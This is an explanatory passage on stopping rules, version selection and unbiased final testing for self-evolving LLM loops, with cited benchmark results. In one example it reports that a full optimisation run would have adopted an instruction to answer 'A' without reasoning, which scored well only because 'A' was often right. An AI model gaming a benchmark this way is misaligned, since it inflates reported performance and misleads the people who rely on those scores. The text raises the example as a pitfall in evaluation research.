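An acceptance test that stays valid when stopped early limits false acceptances, but a rejection doesn't show that the candidate is worthless. With 10 disagreements, PACE's betting test misses a 10-point gain 94% of the time, so even thirty rejections in a row are weak evidence that none of the candidates was better. They also can't rule out improvements that the proposer never suggested.

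A team can test a narrower claim, that the current proposer's edits no longer help enough to be worthwhile. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) do this in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, using the same paired results that acceptance tests use. They point out that the incumbent's score is a poor guide because it doesn't change after a rejection, however good or bad the candidate was.

Their method bets against the claim that each proposal has an expected gain of at least ε. For each task, X is 1 if the candidate wins, −1 if it loses and 0 if the versions tie. The method multiplies its wealth by

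1 + λ(ε − X),

so losses and ties count as evidence for stopping. It starts a new bet every round, so that early gains don't hide a later stall, and stops the loop when any bet's wealth reaches 1/δ.

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, each tie multiplies the wealth by 1.005, so if every task is a tie, the wealth reaches 20 after about three rounds of 200 tasks or 15 rounds of 40. Disagreements between the versions make the evidence much noisier. If the versions disagree on a quarter of the tasks in each 40-task round and the edits have no effect on average, then even with the best fixed bet it takes about 370 rounds to rule out a gain of 1 point per proposal, or about 15 rounds to rule out 5 points.

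Yin and colleagues tested the method with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 on loops that edited an agent's skill document:

| Benchmark | Stopped at round | Full budget | Tokens saved | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 | 40 | 91.6% | 82.43% | 82.00% |
| GSM8K | 4 | 40 | 89.8% | 97.40% | 98.20% |
| OfficeQA | 8 | 16 | 48.4% | 32.56% | 33.72% |

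None of these differences in accuracy is statistically significant. But on GSM8K, stopping early also gave lower accuracy with two other models. The average loss across the three models was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.45 if the results are independent, so stopping early probably does reduce accuracy slightly. On a spreadsheet benchmark, where gains continued until round 11, the method correctly let the loop run.

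If every proposal has an expected gain of at least ε, setting δ = 0.05 guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ = 20 rounds. This is weaker than guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of stopping too early.

The condition is also hard to meet, because real proposers produce both good and bad edits. Suppose one proposal in ten adds 5 points and the other nine each lose 1. The average proposal loses 0.4 points, so the evidence for stopping will tend to grow. Yet a loop with a perfect acceptance test would keep only the good edits and gain 0.5 points per round on average. The method can therefore stop a loop that is still improving.

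### Which version to return

When the loop stops, it can return the last version, the version with the highest score, or the version that does best when measured again. The last version is a reasonable choice if every accepted edit passed a strict test, but it may be worse than an earlier version if the loop accepted edits greedily. The highest-scoring version often has an inflated score.

This inflation can easily be mistaken for room to improve, as Shrivastava's results show. Choosing the best-scoring of six drafts for each question raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shrivastava takes this as evidence that a much better draft usually exists and only needs to be found. But random error with a standard deviation of 0.09 in each score would produce about the same gain even if all six drafts were equally good.

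Retesting a short list of versions on fresh tasks avoids most of this problem. In the invented run of four edits, version 4 had the highest measured score, but version 3's true score was 5 points higher than version 4's. If the team tested each on its own draw of 400 new tasks, it would choose version 3 about 94% of the time. The short list should include the starting version, since the loop may not have improved on it.

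In *LLM-AR*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise rules for predicting which startup founders would succeed. Because the revisions weren't guaranteed to keep improving the rules, they compared rules from four of the ten iterations on separate validation data and kept the set that scored best, which wasn't necessarily the last.

Yin and colleagues instead estimate when worthwhile gains ended and return the incumbent from just before that point. On the maths benchmark LiveMath, their method stopped at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. The full run would have continued to round 16 and accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which scored well only because "A" was so often the right answer.

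### The final test

A version's score is biased if it comes from the data used to choose that version. In *LLM-AR*, precision (the share of founders predicted to succeed who did) averaged 66.2% on the validation data and 59.5% on held-out test data. Chen and colleagues had also tuned the prediction thresholds on the validation data, so choosing among iterations explains only part of the drop. Of the twelve data splits, the one with the highest validation score on their main measure fell from 64.0% to 40.2% on the test data, while the one with the lowest rose from 34.9% to 43.0%.

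Kumar and colleagues found a similar drop in a separate search over agent configurations. On nine benchmarks with test data, the configurations with the highest validation scores averaged 73.8% in validation and 66.2% on the test tasks. One fell from 90.5% to 69.6%, though three improved. For the workflow loop, they report the highest evaluation score from each run, so those figures are probably somewhat too high.

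A team therefore needs three separate sets of tasks for running the loop, choosing among the finalists, and scoring the winner. With 400 final tasks, a score of 0.75 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Running the starting version on the same final tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the total gain on tasks of that kind. If the team restarts the loop because it dislikes the result, the final tasks have influenced the search, so the next final score needs new tasks.
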